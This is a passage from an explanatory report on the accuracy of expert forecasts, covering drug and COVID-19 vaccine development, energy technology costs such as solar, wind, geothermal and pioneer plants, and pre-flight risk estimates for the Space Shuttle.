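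However, all five repeats failed, so anyone who habitually predicted failure would have scored well. The study therefore can't show whether anyone could distinguish sound experiments from unsound ones, and the influential researchers may have done better only because they were more pessimistic. Scientists also considered two of the repeats uninterpretable. Some forecasters may have been right about the biology but underestimated how hard it is for another laboratory to copy a delicate experiment.

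Even a sound laboratory result may not lead to a treatment. In 101 articles published in six top basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, researchers clearly promised a major clinical use for their findings. By 2003, 27 of the promised technologies had been tested in randomised trials. Five were licensed and one was widely used. In *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*, Kimmelman and London (2011) attribute poor predictions at this stage partly to researchers paying too little attention to weaknesses in preclinical studies.

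### Historical success rates and the COVID-19 vaccine

Companies normally test a new medicine in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit, and phase 3 measures the benefit in a large trial. According to *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, 30% of drugs and vaccines fail in phase 1, 69% of the remainder fail in phase 2, and 42% of those left fail in phase 3. Of those that pass phase 3, 15% do not get regulatory approval. A product entering phase 1 therefore has about an 11% chance of approval (0.70 × 0.31 × 0.58 × 0.85). This is a baseline for judging experts who predict that a particular new drug is more likely than average to succeed.

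For *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (2020), McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues interviewed 16 vaccine experts, showing them the historical rates and asking them to adjust the figures for a well-funded COVID-19 vaccine. At most eight of the experts gave a number for any one stage.

| Chance of passing | Simple vaccines, historically | Complex vaccines, historically | Experts on a COVID-19 vaccine |
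|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical tests | 40% | 40% | 66% |
| Phase 1 | 70% | 50% | 78% |
| Phase 2 | 45% | 20% | 67% |
| Phase 3 | 70% | 60% | 46% |
| All four stages | 9% | 2% | 16% |

The experts expected that, because of the urgency, more weak candidates would get through the early stages and then fail in phase 3. They also favoured types of vaccine that had already been licensed, especially those based on protein fragments. The first two vaccines to succeed used messenger RNA, a method that had never before produced a licensed vaccine.

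McDonnell and colleagues fed the experts' answers into a simulation of all the vaccines in development. In October 2020, not counting emergency authorisations, it gave less than a 2% chance that a major regulator would approve one that year, even conditionally, and a 50% chance by the end of April 2021. The European Commission granted the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine a conditional marketing authorisation on 21 December 2020. Much of the error came from overestimating how long phase 3 would take. The experts thought nine months was most likely, but Pfizer announced its first efficacy result 15 weeks after its large trial began.

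Another panel made a similar mistake. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 vaccine specialists in late June 2020, asking each for the soonest, best-guess and latest dates for three milestones. The table compares the panel's typical answers, as listed in McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, with what happened.

| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
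|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| Vaccine available to people at highest risk | February 2021 | March/April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public | June 2021 | September/October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021, for all US adults |

The November date is when Pfizer made its preliminary announcement of 90% efficacy, according to a timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. All three milestones came before the panel's typical "soonest" date, but this is closer to one miss than three because a single fast programme brought all three dates forward. The specialists also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would find no benefit.

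A group that gave full probability distributions did better. McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, combined forecasts from 10 subject experts and 11 forecasters from the top 1% on Metaculus. In June 2020 the group's middle estimate for the first American or European approval of a COVID-19 vaccine was May 2021, five months after the actual date in December 2020. Its 80% range, from November 2020 to August 2022, did include that date. By September its middle estimate for an American emergency authorisation was January 2021, only a month too late, although this question was narrower than June's. The group greatly underestimated efficacy, expecting about 50% from a vaccine with emergency authorisation, whereas Pfizer reported 95% for its vaccine. The experts and the Metaculus forecasters did not differ reliably in accuracy,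 but only six questions could be scored.

All these panels predicted a vaccine months too late, but a forecast based on past vaccines would have been years too late. *A Revisit to the Research Updates of Drugs, Vaccines, and Bioinformatics Approaches* puts the usual development time at 4 to 28 years and cites a New York Times estimate that a COVID-19 vaccine could arrive in 2036. The first vaccines were approved within 326 days of the sequencing of the virus's genome, according to *Pandemic preparedness and response*. The experts beat the historical baseline on timing, whereas trial investigators had done worse than theirs. The old timelines described companies that finished one stage before paying for the next. The experts knew that developers in 2020 were running trial phases together and preparing factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

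Virus researchers surveyed early in the COVID-19 pandemic judged vaccines better than treatments. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* describes a survey of over 1,000 of them in May 2020. Most thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months, and they chose the Oxford–AstraZeneca and Moderna vaccines as the most promising. Both worked. The treatments they favoured were the antiviral remdesivir and antibodies from recovered patients. They expected little from dexamethasone, a steroid that a large trial soon showed to reduce deaths.

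### Estimating benefits without patient data

Health agencies use health technology assessment to decide whether a treatment's benefits justify its price. Developers increasingly do an early version before any human trial, to decide whether a product is worth pursuing. Their economic models require figures such as the share of patients who will improve. When there are no data, experts estimate these figures in a process called elicitation.

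In *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus* (2023), Gorelova, Rysankova and colleagues asked four immunology clinicians and four laboratory specialists to make predictions about an artificial thymus, which scientists had tried only in mice. The thymus is the organ in which some immune cells mature, and the artificial one is meant for patients with complete DiGeorge syndrome, who lack a working thymus. The experts estimated what share of patients would be eligible, would improve and would die from the treatment. They answered each question twice, once by placing 20 crosses on a chart, each worth 5% probability, and once by dividing 100% among four equal intervals.

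Most of the experts expected roughly 65% to 100% of patients to improve, but one thought 25% to 30% most likely. Their answers about both improvement and deaths differed between the two ways of asking by more than chance would explain, even though they gave them all in one sitting of about half an hour. Everyone used the chart first, so some may have changed their minds. Whatever the cause, a developer could have put noticeably different benefits into an economic model depending on which way it asked.

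Gorelova and colleagues also asked one question with a known answer, the survival rate after existing transplants, which is 73%. One expert's answer was far off, even though that expert had all the required qualifications. The question was a reasonable check on knowledge of the disease, but not on the ability to predict a new treatment. The team wanted to compare questionnaires, not to learn whether the artificial thymus would work, so the study did not test the forecasts.

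Medical researchers' predictions about untested treatments have rarely been checked for accuracy. In *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018) reviewed 21 elicitations, each of which collected estimates from between 2 and 23 experts. Only four concerned products at an early stage. A few teams compared the experts' answers with outside evidence where it existed, and they tended to attribute any disagreement to differences between groups of patients. That may be true, but the same explanation could be used to defend almost any estimate. One team used eight questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give each expert, and 17 of its 19 specialists received a weight of zero. Soares and colleagues found no agreed way to establish whether an elicitation is valid.

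Unchecked expert estimates can make a model look more certain without making it more accurate. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) asked specialists what share of prostate cancer patients with a particular spinal complication would become paraplegic. An existing economic model had treated every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Using six specialists' estimates instead reduced the model's decision uncertainty by 74% to 86%, measured by how much it would be worth paying for perfect information. The reduction would have been just as large if all six had been wrong in the same direction. The estimates did not affect the decision, because the drug was far too expensive by the usual British threshold with or without them.

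Undue optimism in early assessments is much easier to detect later than undue pessimism. If experts are too pessimistic about a product and its developer abandons it, no trial will ever show that they were wrong.

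## How well do experts predict the cost and performance of new energy technologies?

Overly pessimistic forecasts are easier to detect in energy than in medicine. Governments kept supporting solar panels and wind turbines even though specialists expected costs to fall only slowly, so researchers can now compare those forecasts with actual prices. Costs fell much faster than the specialists expected. By contrast, people planning new kinds of energy plants have usually expected them to be cheaper and more reliable than they turned out to be.

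### Learning curves

The learning curve, the usual baseline for a cost forecast, is also known as Wright's law or an experience curve. Its formula is:

cost = *a* × (cumulative output)^(−*b*)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* determines how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.322, that factor is 0.8, so every doubling cuts the cost by 20%. This percentage is called the learning rate. The table shows an example in which the first unit costs $100.

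| Cumulative output | Doublings so far | Cost of the latest unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100 |
| 2 | 1 | $80 |
| 4 | 2 | $64 |
| 16 | 4 | $41 |
| 1,024 | 10 | $11 |

Making the second unit brings a 20% saving, but a manufacturer that has made 512 units must make another 512 to get the next 20% saving. Makers of small factory-made products can double their total output many times quickly, while a technology whose unit is a whole power station may never get past a few doublings.

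Some forecasters instead use a version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two rules give the same forecast unless the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative output doubles every three years, for example, a 20% learning rate amounts to a fall in cost of about 7% a year.

Forecasters cannot fit either rule directly to an unbuilt technology because it has no sales history. They have to borrow a learning rate from another technology and decide which production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows how much the second choice matters for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Nearly all of the roughly 24 gigawatts installed is alkaline, an old type, and very little is PEM, a newer one.

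Suppose that 1 of the 24 gigawatts is PEM, that the learning rate is 20% and that manufacturers add 31 gigawatts of PEM. If PEM machines benefit only from their own production, that production doubles five times and their cost falls by 67%. If they benefit from the combined production of both types, the same 31 gigawatts is little more than one doubling, and their cost falls by 23%. In Atouife and Jenkins's scenarios, this choice determined whether PEM machines ever became cheaper than alkaline machines made in the West. Although a learning curve looks like arithmetic, its forecast for a new technology can depend heavily on expert judgment about which production to count.

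### Experts against formulas

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made the first systematic comparison of the two approaches. They chose six energy technologies for which they had both expert elicitations and records of actual costs. They compared forecasts from the experts and from four statistical models with actual costs in 2019. The models predicted costs from either cumulative output or the passage of time. The forecasts started from various past years and looked at most ten years ahead.

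Models predicted the 2019 costs of energy technologies more accurately than experts did, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from the Italian climate research centre CMCC that includes the researchers' own account of the results. The range between a forecast's 5th and 95th percentiles should contain the true value 90% of the time. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

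However, both approaches underestimated progress. Median forecasts were higher than actual costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, so costs fell faster than past data or expert opinion implied.

The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in all or even most cases. They could compare only a few technologies, and some of the experts' ranges included the true cost. Five out of six is also weaker evidence of pessimism than it may seem. If each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, five or more of the six would be too high about 11% of the time. The technologies were also not independent, because the same policies and market conditions affected several of them.

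Meng and colleagues also produced 2030 forecasts for ten technologies. The experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The models' wider ranges may partly explain why they contained the actual values more often, but can't explain why the models' medians were closer to those values.

### Solar and wind power

Experts overestimated the future cost of solar power by a wide margin. Between 2008 and 2011, several research teams asked experts what solar power would cost in 2030. By 2017–18, the actual price was already below the experts' median forecasts for 2030, according to *Future Prospects of Direct Air Capture Technologies*, which cites a 2019 study by Nemet.

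The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested to Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that fast. A forecaster who wants to seem sensible will stay close to the recent trend. That would explain why experts and trend-based models made the same kind of mistake, but none of these studies tested whether forecasters had this motive.

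Wind specialists were also too pessimistic, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021). In 2015 the laboratory and its partners surveyed 163 of them about the typical cost of wind electricity over a project's lifetime. The median forecasts had costs falling by 24–30% between 2014 and 2030, depending on the kind of wind farm. By 2019, onshore costs had already fallen by 28–36% and offshore costs by 28–49%, about as much in five years as the experts had expected in sixteen. Costs even fell below the experts' low scenario, which was supposed to have only a 10% chance of happening.

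In the survey, the experts were told to ignore changes in interest rates and the prices of materials such as steel, both of which then fell. These falls explain only a small part of the gap between forecast and actual costs, equal to perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Governments also began to make developers compete for contracts in auctions, which may have pushed prices down more than the experts expected.

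The experts' error on turbine size was much smaller than their error on cost. In 2015 they expected the typical new offshore turbine in Europe to grow from 3.4 megawatts to 11 megawatts by 2030. It grew faster than they expected, reaching 7 megawatts by 2019, so 47% of the expected growth took place in the first 31% of the time.

Extrapolating from a learning curve would not have corrected the experts' wind forecasts. Onshore wind had become 10–20% cheaper with each doubling of capacity, and the experts' median forecasts were consistent with that, but from 2014 to 2019 the rate was 35–46%. Some studies found that offshore costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extending the trend would probably have meant forecasting further increases. The experts at least foresaw that offshore costs would start to fall. So although Meng and colleagues found that formulas did better than experts on average,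 a formula can still miss a change of direction that experts foresee.

The experts who left a wider gap between their low and median forecasts were more accurate, as were those who were more optimistic in both. For onshore wind, experts with broad knowledge of markets or whole systems did better than specialists in components. The type of organisation the experts worked for made no detectable difference.

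In 2020 the researchers repeated the survey with 140 specialists, some of whom had taken part before.

| | 2015 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median expected fall in cost by 2050 | 35–41% from 2014 | 37–49% from 2019 |
| Typical new onshore turbine | 3.25 megawatts in 2030 | 5.5 megawatts in 2035 |
| Typical new offshore turbine | 11 megawatts in 2030 | 17 megawatts in 2035 |

The experts now forecast costs in 2050 that were 43–54% lower than the 2015 group had expected. Almost all of this revision came from a lower starting point, because the expected percentage falls were similar in both surveys, including in the low and high scenarios. After costs dropped below the bottom of the previous range, the experts moved the whole range down but did not make it much wider in percentage terms. Their median forecast for onshore wind implied a learning rate of about 13%, which was back within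 the historical band.

That caution may prove right. Five unusually good years do not establish a new trend, and Quartz reported that solar prices rose in early 2021 because of a shortage of polysilicon, a material used in the panels. But Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *Clean technology cost projections*, note recent findings that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. They assembled over 33,000 figures from 114 studies.

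### New kinds of plant

In the late 1970s the United States wanted to replace imported oil with fuel made from coal and shale, and planners needed to know what the plants would cost. In a RAND report, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979) looked at ten pioneering energy projects. Cost estimates for all ten had risen sharply, even after adjusting for inflation. Companies had finished only four of the plants, and three of those performed poorly.

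RAND followed this with a larger statistical study, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981). Merrow, Phillips and Myers obtained confidential data from 34 companies on 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants, most of which were the first of their kind. The researchers compared each plant's actual cost with estimates made at several stages of its development, beginning with early research.

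Cost underestimates were common. Three factors explained most of the variation in the errors: how much the technology differed from that of earlier plants, how well planners had defined the site and other details of the project, and how complex the plant was. Inflation, new regulations, changes in a project's scope, bad weather and strikes, the usual excuses, were not the main causes. Over half of the plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after starting up, when early faults might have been expected to be under control. Plants that used new technology or handled solid materials had the most trouble.

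All 44 plants were completed. The sample excludes projects that companies abandoned because their estimates kept rising, so early estimates may have been worse overall.

Merrow and colleagues concluded that if estimates are most optimistic for the least familiar designs, comparisons between old and new processes will routinely favour the new ones. This conclusion applies well beyond chemical plants. Planners can correct for the bias because the causes of the errors are visible early. A company knows long before construction whether its process is new, whether it handles solids and whether engineers have studied the site.

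Success rates for carbon capture and storage projects, which take carbon dioxide from industrial plants or power stations and store it underground, vary widely depending on which projects are counted. *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage* (Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports a failure rate of over 80% for proposed projects. Worldwide, developers had cancelled or indefinitely suspended more than 100 of the 149 storage projects they had planned to have running by 2020. In the United States, the team could document 39 of 51 projects, and developers had built 20 of those.

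Completion rates varied widely by type of project. Developers built over 70% of the proposed projects at natural gas processing plants, where companies have separated carbon dioxide commercially since the 1970s. At power stations, where the process was much less mature, close to 90% of the proposed capacity was never built.

A cancelled project does not necessarily mean that a forecast failed, because few developers state a probability of success and some may propose more projects than they expect to finish. Engineering was not always the problem either. Abdulla and colleagues found that the credibility of a project's revenues and government incentives was among the best predictors of whether it would succeed, along with its capital cost and the readiness of its technology. Fourteen specialists interviewed by the team also gave weight to these factors. But the specialists were explaining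 outcomes that had already occurred, which is easier than predicting them.

Nuclear power has a longer record, and Atouife and Jenkins note that reactor costs have in some cases risen with experience. How countries organised construction seems to have mattered. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, costs stayed stable or fell in France during the 1970s and 1980s and in South Korea, where stable networks of suppliers built standard designs in series. In the United States, builders adapted reactors to individual sites, utilities and regulations, and costs escalated. A forecaster in 1970 who understood reactor physics perfectly could still have misjudged American costs badly by assuming that the industry would settle on one design.

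Fusion researchers have mostly had to forecast dates. Takeda (2023) used 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 to track these forecasts, and found that the expected wait rose and then fell. Researchers were optimistic until the 1980s and then lost confidence. The expected wait for commercial fusion peaked at 53 years in 2001, and the wait for a demonstration peaked at 29.2 years in 2006. Confidence returned in the 2010s. In *Fusion power's future* (2022), the physicist Peter Turchi recalls from 60 years in the field that the wait kept growing. When research programmes were 10 years old, a reactor was said to be 10 years away; when they were 20 years old, it was said to be 20 years away; and so on. His account is a memory of briefings rather than a systematic count.

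Takeda, who is also chief strategist of a fusion start-up, told Gizmodo that scientists had estimated two decades earlier that fusion was 28.3 years away and now estimated 17.8 years. This is progress, as Takeda said, but the wait shrank by only 10.5 years in 20, so the expected date moved about nine and a half years later. Some of the delay may be due to fusion receiving less funding than the forecasters assumed, which makes it harder to judge their accuracy.

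### Mass-produced goods and one-off plants

These cases seem to show that experts are too pessimistic about mass-produced goods and too optimistic about first-of-a-kind plants, but the forecasters differed as well as the technologies. The solar and wind specialists were answering researchers' questions about a whole industry, while the pioneer plant estimates came from companies considering a particular investment. These companies may have been optimistic because they wanted their projects to go ahead.

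Some evidence suggests that the type of technology also matters. All the plants in the 1981 RAND study belonged to companies with an interest in building them, yet cost errors still varied with the novelty of the design. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the models gave lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies, which consist of many similar units, and higher costs for less modular ones. This pattern would be expected if experts underestimate the benefits of mass production and the difficulties of large plants, but the forecasts can't be checked against actual costs until 2030.

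Several cases do not fit neatly into a division between large construction projects and factory-made products. Offshore wind farms are large construction projects in a harsh environment, but their costs fell much faster than experts expected. Factories make their turbines in series, so perhaps they belong partly in each group. Gas processing plants with carbon capture are also large, yet most of the proposed projects succeeded, which suggests that size alone is not the problem. The costs of American nuclear reactors kept rising long after the first one, so building more of something does little to lower its cost if each one is different.

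Electrolysers are also a difficult case because companies may build fewer of them than forecasters expect. Factories can mass-produce their core parts, so the simple rule would predict that cost forecasts are too pessimistic. But by 2024 companies had announced 520 gigawatts of projects and made final investment decisions on only 20, according to Atouife and Jenkins. If the expected production never happens, forecasters could be right about the learning rate and still predict costs that are too low.

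Experts tend to underestimate progress in products that factories already make in growing numbers. They also tend to underestimate problems in plants that combine untried parts or need a new design each time. The first pattern is less certain because Meng and colleagues could test only technologies that had a recorded cost in 2019. Products that never reached the market had no price to compare with their forecasts, so the test left out some of the cases in which experts were most likely to have been too optimistic.

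### Asking about the design instead of the cost

If experts are poor at forecasting costs, an organisation could instead ask them about a technology's characteristics, which they know more about. Sievert and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*. They divide a technology into components, and experts rate how complex each component is and how much builders must customise it for each site or user. The researchers then project each component's cost from the historical learning rates of mature technologies with similar characteristics.

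Suppose a new plant costs $100 million. Standard fans account for $40 million and have a learning rate of 20%. The other $60 million is for a structure that engineers must redesign for every site, which has a learning rate of 5%. After five doublings of cumulative production, the fans cost $13 million and the structure costs $46 million, for a total of about $60 million. Applying the 20% rate to the whole plant would have predicted $33 million. The plant's overall learning rate falls as production grows because the slowly improving structure makes up a growing share of the cost.

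Sievert and colleagues validated the method against outcomes that were already known. This is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. Anyone who rates a solar panel today knows how cheap solar panels became, and this could influence the rating.

The method also applies its learning rates to an estimated initial cost, which the RAND studies found that companies often underestimate for a new kind of plant. If the first plant costs twice the estimate, every later cost on the curve will also be twice its estimate.

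Sievert and colleagues applied their method to three designs for direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air. *Future Prospects of Direct Air Capture Technologies* had asked 18 experts about costs directly, though four did not answer those questions. The median forecast was that removing a ton would still cost around $200 by the middle of the century, but the experts disagreed about which of the two main designs would prevail. It is too early to check either set of projections against actual results.

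The disagreement is sharper for geothermal power, which uses underground heat to generate electricity. In 2024 the IEA used expert elicitation to project that costs could fall by as much as 80% by 2035. At a learning rate of 20%, that would take about seven doublings of cumulative output, or roughly a 150-fold increase. A new variant could achieve this increase more easily than an established technology because its cumulative output is close to zero.

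*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) gives reasons to doubt the forecast. It lists all 514 geothermal plants built over seven decades and includes costs for 206 of them. Costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of worldwide capacity (90% confidence interval: 2.6% to 41.2%). Developers had used many of the hottest and most accessible sites first, and drillers could apply little of what they learned at one site to another.

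Two newer designs might avoid some of these difficulties. Enhanced systems fracture the rock to let water through, while closed-loop systems circulate fluid through sealed wells, so they need no natural underground water. The team asked experts to rate both designs and conventional plants. Higher ratings imply slower falls in cost.

| Design | Complexity | Need for customisation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.0 | 2.4 |
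| Enhanced | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Closed-loop | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The new designs need slightly less customisation but are more complex, so Mueller and colleagues think rapid cost reductions worldwide are unlikely. They are more hopeful about the United States, where large areas of similar rock and an experienced oil and gas industry make it easier to reuse knowledge. American costs have fallen by about 18% per doubling, although there is only 70% confidence that they have fallen at all. Another study projects that the cost of enhanced systems there will fall by 50–75% by 2050, which the team considers plausible if companies build enough of them.

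One weakness of the ratings is that they varied among the experts, most of all for conventional plants, whose difficulty depends heavily on local geology. Judging closed-loop systems by the historical record may also be too harsh, because they depend less on finding exceptional sites. But the IEA projected a specific figure for 2035, so by then it should be clear whether the cost forecasts or the design ratings were the better guide.

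## How well were spacecraft and rocket failures predicted before flight?

Forecasts of a rocket's probability of failure are harder to check than cost forecasts, because researchers can observe only whether each flight succeeds or fails, and most programmes make few flights. The Space Shuttle is the best-documented case. Several groups estimated its risk numerically, and NASA, the American space agency, then launched it 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost two vehicles and their crews: Challenger in January 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia in 2003, on the 113th.

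### Estimates before the Challenger accident

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

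Feynman gathered the engineers' figures after the accident, which may have influenced them. Other groups had produced estimates earlier, because NASA planned to launch plutonium power supplies on the Shuttle and the White House wanted to know the danger. They focused on the two solid-fuel boosters that helped lift the vehicle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, a federal safety panel put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, based on 1,903 earlier launches of solid rockets. In a 1983 report for the Air Force, Teledyne Energy Systems predicted one booster failure in every 35 Shuttle launches, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*.

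Louis Ullian, the launch range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 24. Many of the failures came on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and perhaps 1 in 100 with special care. The Shuttle used two boosters, so its risk of a booster failure was double these rates.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Basis |
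|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | Shuttle loss: 1 in 100,000 | Engineering judgment |
| Federal safety panel | Booster failure: 1 in 1,000 | 1,903 earlier launches |
| Working engineers | Shuttle loss: about 1 in 100 | Professional judgment |
| Feynman, from Ullian's count | Booster failure: 1 in 25 to 1 in 50 flights | Nearly 2,900 earlier flights |
| Teledyne | Booster failure: 1 in 35 flights | Past failures of military and NASA rockets |

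The managers' figure may have started as a target. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress that one failure in 100,000 uses was a "design objective", which the agency had set by judgment rather than calculation. A NASA safety document from 1985 stated that the probability of success on a crewed mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. The figure also varied. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a later director of Shuttle operations gave NASA's pre-accident estimate as 1 in 10,000.

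Silveira distrusted historical failure rates because they did not reflect better designs and the extra safety margins on crewed rockets. He said NASA had once made such calculations for the Apollo Moon missions but "threw away the study" because it was so pessimistic.

### What 24 successful flights could show

Before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If each flight has the same independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

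(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a failure, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate was about 3/24, or 12.5% (the exact figure is 11.7%). Its record was therefore compatible with a risk of about 1 in 8 per flight.

| True chance of losing a Shuttle | Chance of 24 successes in a row |
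|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 35 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

The Shuttle's perfect record before Challenger was very weak evidence about whether NASA's managers or its engineers were right. That record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' failure estimate of 1 in 100,000 as under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. To support the managers' figure from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 successes in a row. Even supporting a figure of 1 in 100 would have taken about 300, more than twice as many flights as the Shuttle ever made.

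Apollo's success was also a poor reason to discard a pessimistic study. Eleven crewed Apollo flights returned their crews safely, but that record is compatible with a chance of losing the crew as high as 24% per flight.

Engineers also had evidence from inspecting the Shuttle's boosters after flights. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep as this erosion, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. Similarly, a new bridge's design has failed if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, even if the bridge doesn't collapse.

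Officials counted flights as successes when they should also have counted them as warnings. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the NASA manager in charge of the booster motors waived a launch restriction for six consecutive flights before Challenger. The manager was supposed to notify higher-level managers but did not.

### The risk in hindsight

At the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA estimated how dangerous the early flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's latest probabilistic risk assessment to the Shuttle as it was at various points in its history. In such an assessment, analysts list the sequences of events that could destroy the vehicle, estimate their probabilities and add them up.

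*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the risk on the first shuttle flight, from NASA's study, as 1 in 12. A Florida Today story about the study, quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), has slightly different figures. It gives the risk as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16 and 1 in 90 by 2011. By either account, the early risk was about ten times the working engineers' estimate and ten thousand times the managers'.

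These figures come from a model, so they are also uncertain. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would have had 2.5 losses in 25 flights on average, and it had one. But a programme with that risk would have at most one loss in 25 flights about 27% of the time, so the model's result is plausible.

A risk assessment includes only the sequences of events that analysts list. In both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, a fault in one part of the Shuttle damaged another. Gas leaking from a booster burned into Challenger's fuel tank, and insulating foam from Columbia's tank punctured its wing. Tests of separate components tend to miss such interactions, and testing the complete vehicle many times in flight conditions is too expensive.

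Benjamin and colleagues estimated what a detailed assessment would have found just before the Challenger flight. They took the model's figures for the early Shuttle but gave booster failure and debris strikes the much lower probabilities that analysts assigned to them at the end of the programme. This produced a risk of roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of the actual risk. The estimate is only a rough guide to what analysts in 1986 would have believed, but it suggests that a careful assessment would have been far more accurate than the managers' figure, though still several times too low.

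Assessments remained too optimistic after Challenger. A contractor's study soon after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78. A 1995 study gave a median of 1 in 145, and another in 1998 gave 1 in 234. The Shuttle made 87 successful flights in a row between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. By the 3/*n* rule, that record was compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 29 per flight.

In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding attribute much of this optimism to analysts concentrating on hardware and neglecting human error. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a wrong exponent in the rocket's flight software. Staff checking the software missed the mistake, testers used default values instead of the real ones, and launch staff who noticed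 something odd did not pursue it. A calculation based on how often components break would not have accounted for any of these errors.

Williams and colleagues propose estimating a project's failure rate by having experts score it on human causes of past failures, such as inadequate testing. They tried this on the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage after its last flight, and the method gave a failure rate of 4.46%, compared with an actual rate of 6.67%. The closeness of these figures is weak evidence for the method, because 6.67% is what one failure in 15 flights would give, and such a record is compatible with true rates from under 1% to about 30%. The scores for individual causes also differed considerably from what had happened.

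Flight experience alone did little to make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin found that the risk hardly changed during the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mostly after engineers learned from the accidents what to fix. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. It later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began hitting the vehicle. Changes after Columbia then cut it by about 35%.

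NASA became better at acting on warnings. In 1995, inspectors found small singe marks on O-rings after two successive flights. This time managers at every level heard about the problem, and NASA stopped launching until it understood the cause.

### Estimates that held up

John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in its last years, said of the early danger that "there was no way to know at the time". That was largely true of the foam, but not of the boosters, whose risk of failure Teledyne had estimated in 1983. Its estimate implied a 52% chance of at least one booster failure in the first 25 flights, compared with 0.025% if the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight.

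Teledyne had a reference class of similar rockets whose failures it could count, and it was not responsible for running the Shuttle. Feynman suspected that NASA's managers either exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to protect their funding or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

Analysts who used historical data still had to judge which rockets resembled the Shuttle's boosters and how much improvements had reduced the risk. The federal panel and Teledyne both used past launches, but the panel's estimate was far lower.

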